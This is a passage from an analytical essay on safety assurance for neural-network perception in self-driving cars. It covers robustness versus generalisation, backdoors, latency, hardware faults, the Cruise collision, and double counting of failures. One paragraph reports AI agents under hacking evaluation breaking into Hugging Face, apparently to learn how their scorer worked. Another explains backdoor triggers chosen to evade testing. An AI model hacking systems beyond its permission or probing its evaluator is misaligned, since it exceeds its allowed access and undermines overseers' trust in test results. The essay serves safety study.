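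The type of claim is a better guide than the weather to whether a failure concerns robustness or generalisation. A robustness claim compares two versions of the same scene, while a generalisation claim is about the error rate across many scenes. Suppose the detector misses 30 out of 1,000 people in fog, and engineers also have a clear-weather image of each person in the same place. If the detector also misses 20 of the 30 in the clear images, fog explains only the other ten misses. But the error rate in fog is still 3 per cent, because a car in fog would have missed all 30.

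The robustness comparison stops making sense when the fog is so thick that no person could see the pedestrian, because it is unreasonable to require the detector to give the same answer as in clear weather. The hazard remains, so the manufacturer has to use another sensor, slow the car down or exclude thick fog from the operational design domain.

### What the four leave out

The Cruise taxi's acceleration points to the most important gap, which is wrong objectives. Training adjusts a network to do well on what its developers measure, which may differ from what they want. Abrecht and colleagues note that a standard measure of error ignores how dangerous each mistake is, although labelling a person as road is far worse than labelling a bus as a truck. A network trained on that measure could be robust, work equally well in every city and use the right features, yet make the wrong trade-off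 between dangerous mistakes and harmless ones.

The problem is larger for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal. In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI described how agents it was evaluating for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the month before. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Better robustness or generalisation would not correct such behaviour, and might make it more effective.

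The four categories partly cover poisoned data. A backdoor is a shortcut that somebody planted, so the methods for finding wrong features may reveal it. An ordinary shortcut causes mistakes whenever the misleading feature appears by chance, but an attacker can choose a trigger that never appears in ordinary traffic. A car could then complete 30,000 demands without a failure and provide no evidence about the backdoor. Engineers would need records of where the training images came from and who could change them. This gap deserves attention because Pavlitska and colleagues, in their joint assessment of safety and security, rated uploading manipulated images as the easiest attack to carry out.

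Late outputs fit the four categories poorly because the definitions of robustness and generalisation do not include time. A detector can label every image correctly and still be too slow. In the Cruise collision, the taxi travelled about 1.4 metres in the 0.16 seconds between the collision checker's prediction and the commands to steer and brake. An engineer can treat lateness as an interaction risk by including a deadline in the contract between components. Abrecht and colleagues similarly treat computing time as a property to evaluate, not as a separate concern, because a late prediction can have the same effect as a false one.

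Sämann and colleagues have good reason to list efficiency separately, because limited hardware also restricts the other remedies. A car that can barely run one network cannot run a second as a backup. A manufacturer might choose a smaller detector to meet the processing deadline and lose accuracy in rain. If each team checks only its own category, nobody may notice that an improvement in one has made another worse.

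The four categories deliberately exclude hardware faults, since they describe how a network can fail when nothing has malfunctioned. But the network still runs on a physical chip, and if it stores its weights as standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, one flipped bit can change a weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Car manufacturers already assess such malfunctions under other standards, so the omission does little harm as long as someone refers the problem to the people who do that work. Gradual damage can easily be missed because two teams may each leave it to the other. A hardware engineer sees an ageing camera as a worn part, while Abrecht and colleagues count it as a change in the data over time.

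The Cruise case also involved failures by the organisation. Koopman reports that the remote assistants knew about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise initially rated the accident as minor and kept its other taxis on the road. No test of a network would have revealed these failures. A safety case therefore also needs evidence about how the company responds to accidents, such as results from exercises in which staff decide whether to stop the fleet.

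### Does overlap matter?

Abrecht and colleagues acknowledge that their fourteen concerns overlap, but argue that this is not a problem because a remedy for the shared part helps with every concern that includes it. They would rather add an entry than use a broad one that hides a useful difference. This is a good defence of overlap in a checklist. If fog appears under both robustness and generalisation, engineers may add simulated fog to existing images and also collect images of real foggy streets. The two tests can reveal different faults, and considering fog twice takes little extra work. Omitting an entry, such as the accuracy of labels, can leave a fault untested.

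Overlap does cause problems when engineers count the failures in each category and then calculate with the totals. Suppose the detector misses 100 out of 100,000 pedestrians. The engineers attribute 50 misses to unfamiliar conditions, 40 to shortcuts and 35 to small disturbances. The total is 125 because 25 misses involve both a shortcut and unfamiliar conditions and are counted twice. Adding the three rates therefore gives 0.125 per cent instead of the true 0.1 per cent. This error is on the safe side, but it could lead the manufacturer to reject a detector that meets its target.

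The same mistake is dangerous when engineers estimate an improvement. If they fix all the shortcuts and all the problems with unfamiliar conditions, they might subtract 90 from the 100 misses and expect ten to remain. But they would have counted 25 misses twice, so the fixes would remove only 65, and the detector would still miss 35 people.

Engineers can avoid counting a failure more than once by summing probabilities over encounters rather than causes. The formula for generalisation error already does this, so a missed image of a person in fog away from a crosswalk adds to the total once, however many explanations the miss has. Engineers can still assign the miss to several categories when deciding what to repair.

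An assessor can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose she thinks a claim about the detector is as likely to be true as false, and the detector is ten times as likely to pass a test on foggy images if the claim is true as if it is false. If the detector passes, her confidence in the claim should rise to 10/11, or 91 per cent. If the result is listed under both robustness and generalisation and she treats it as two independent tests, she will arrive at 100/101, or 99 per cent. The second listing is useful only if it leads her to ask for a different test.
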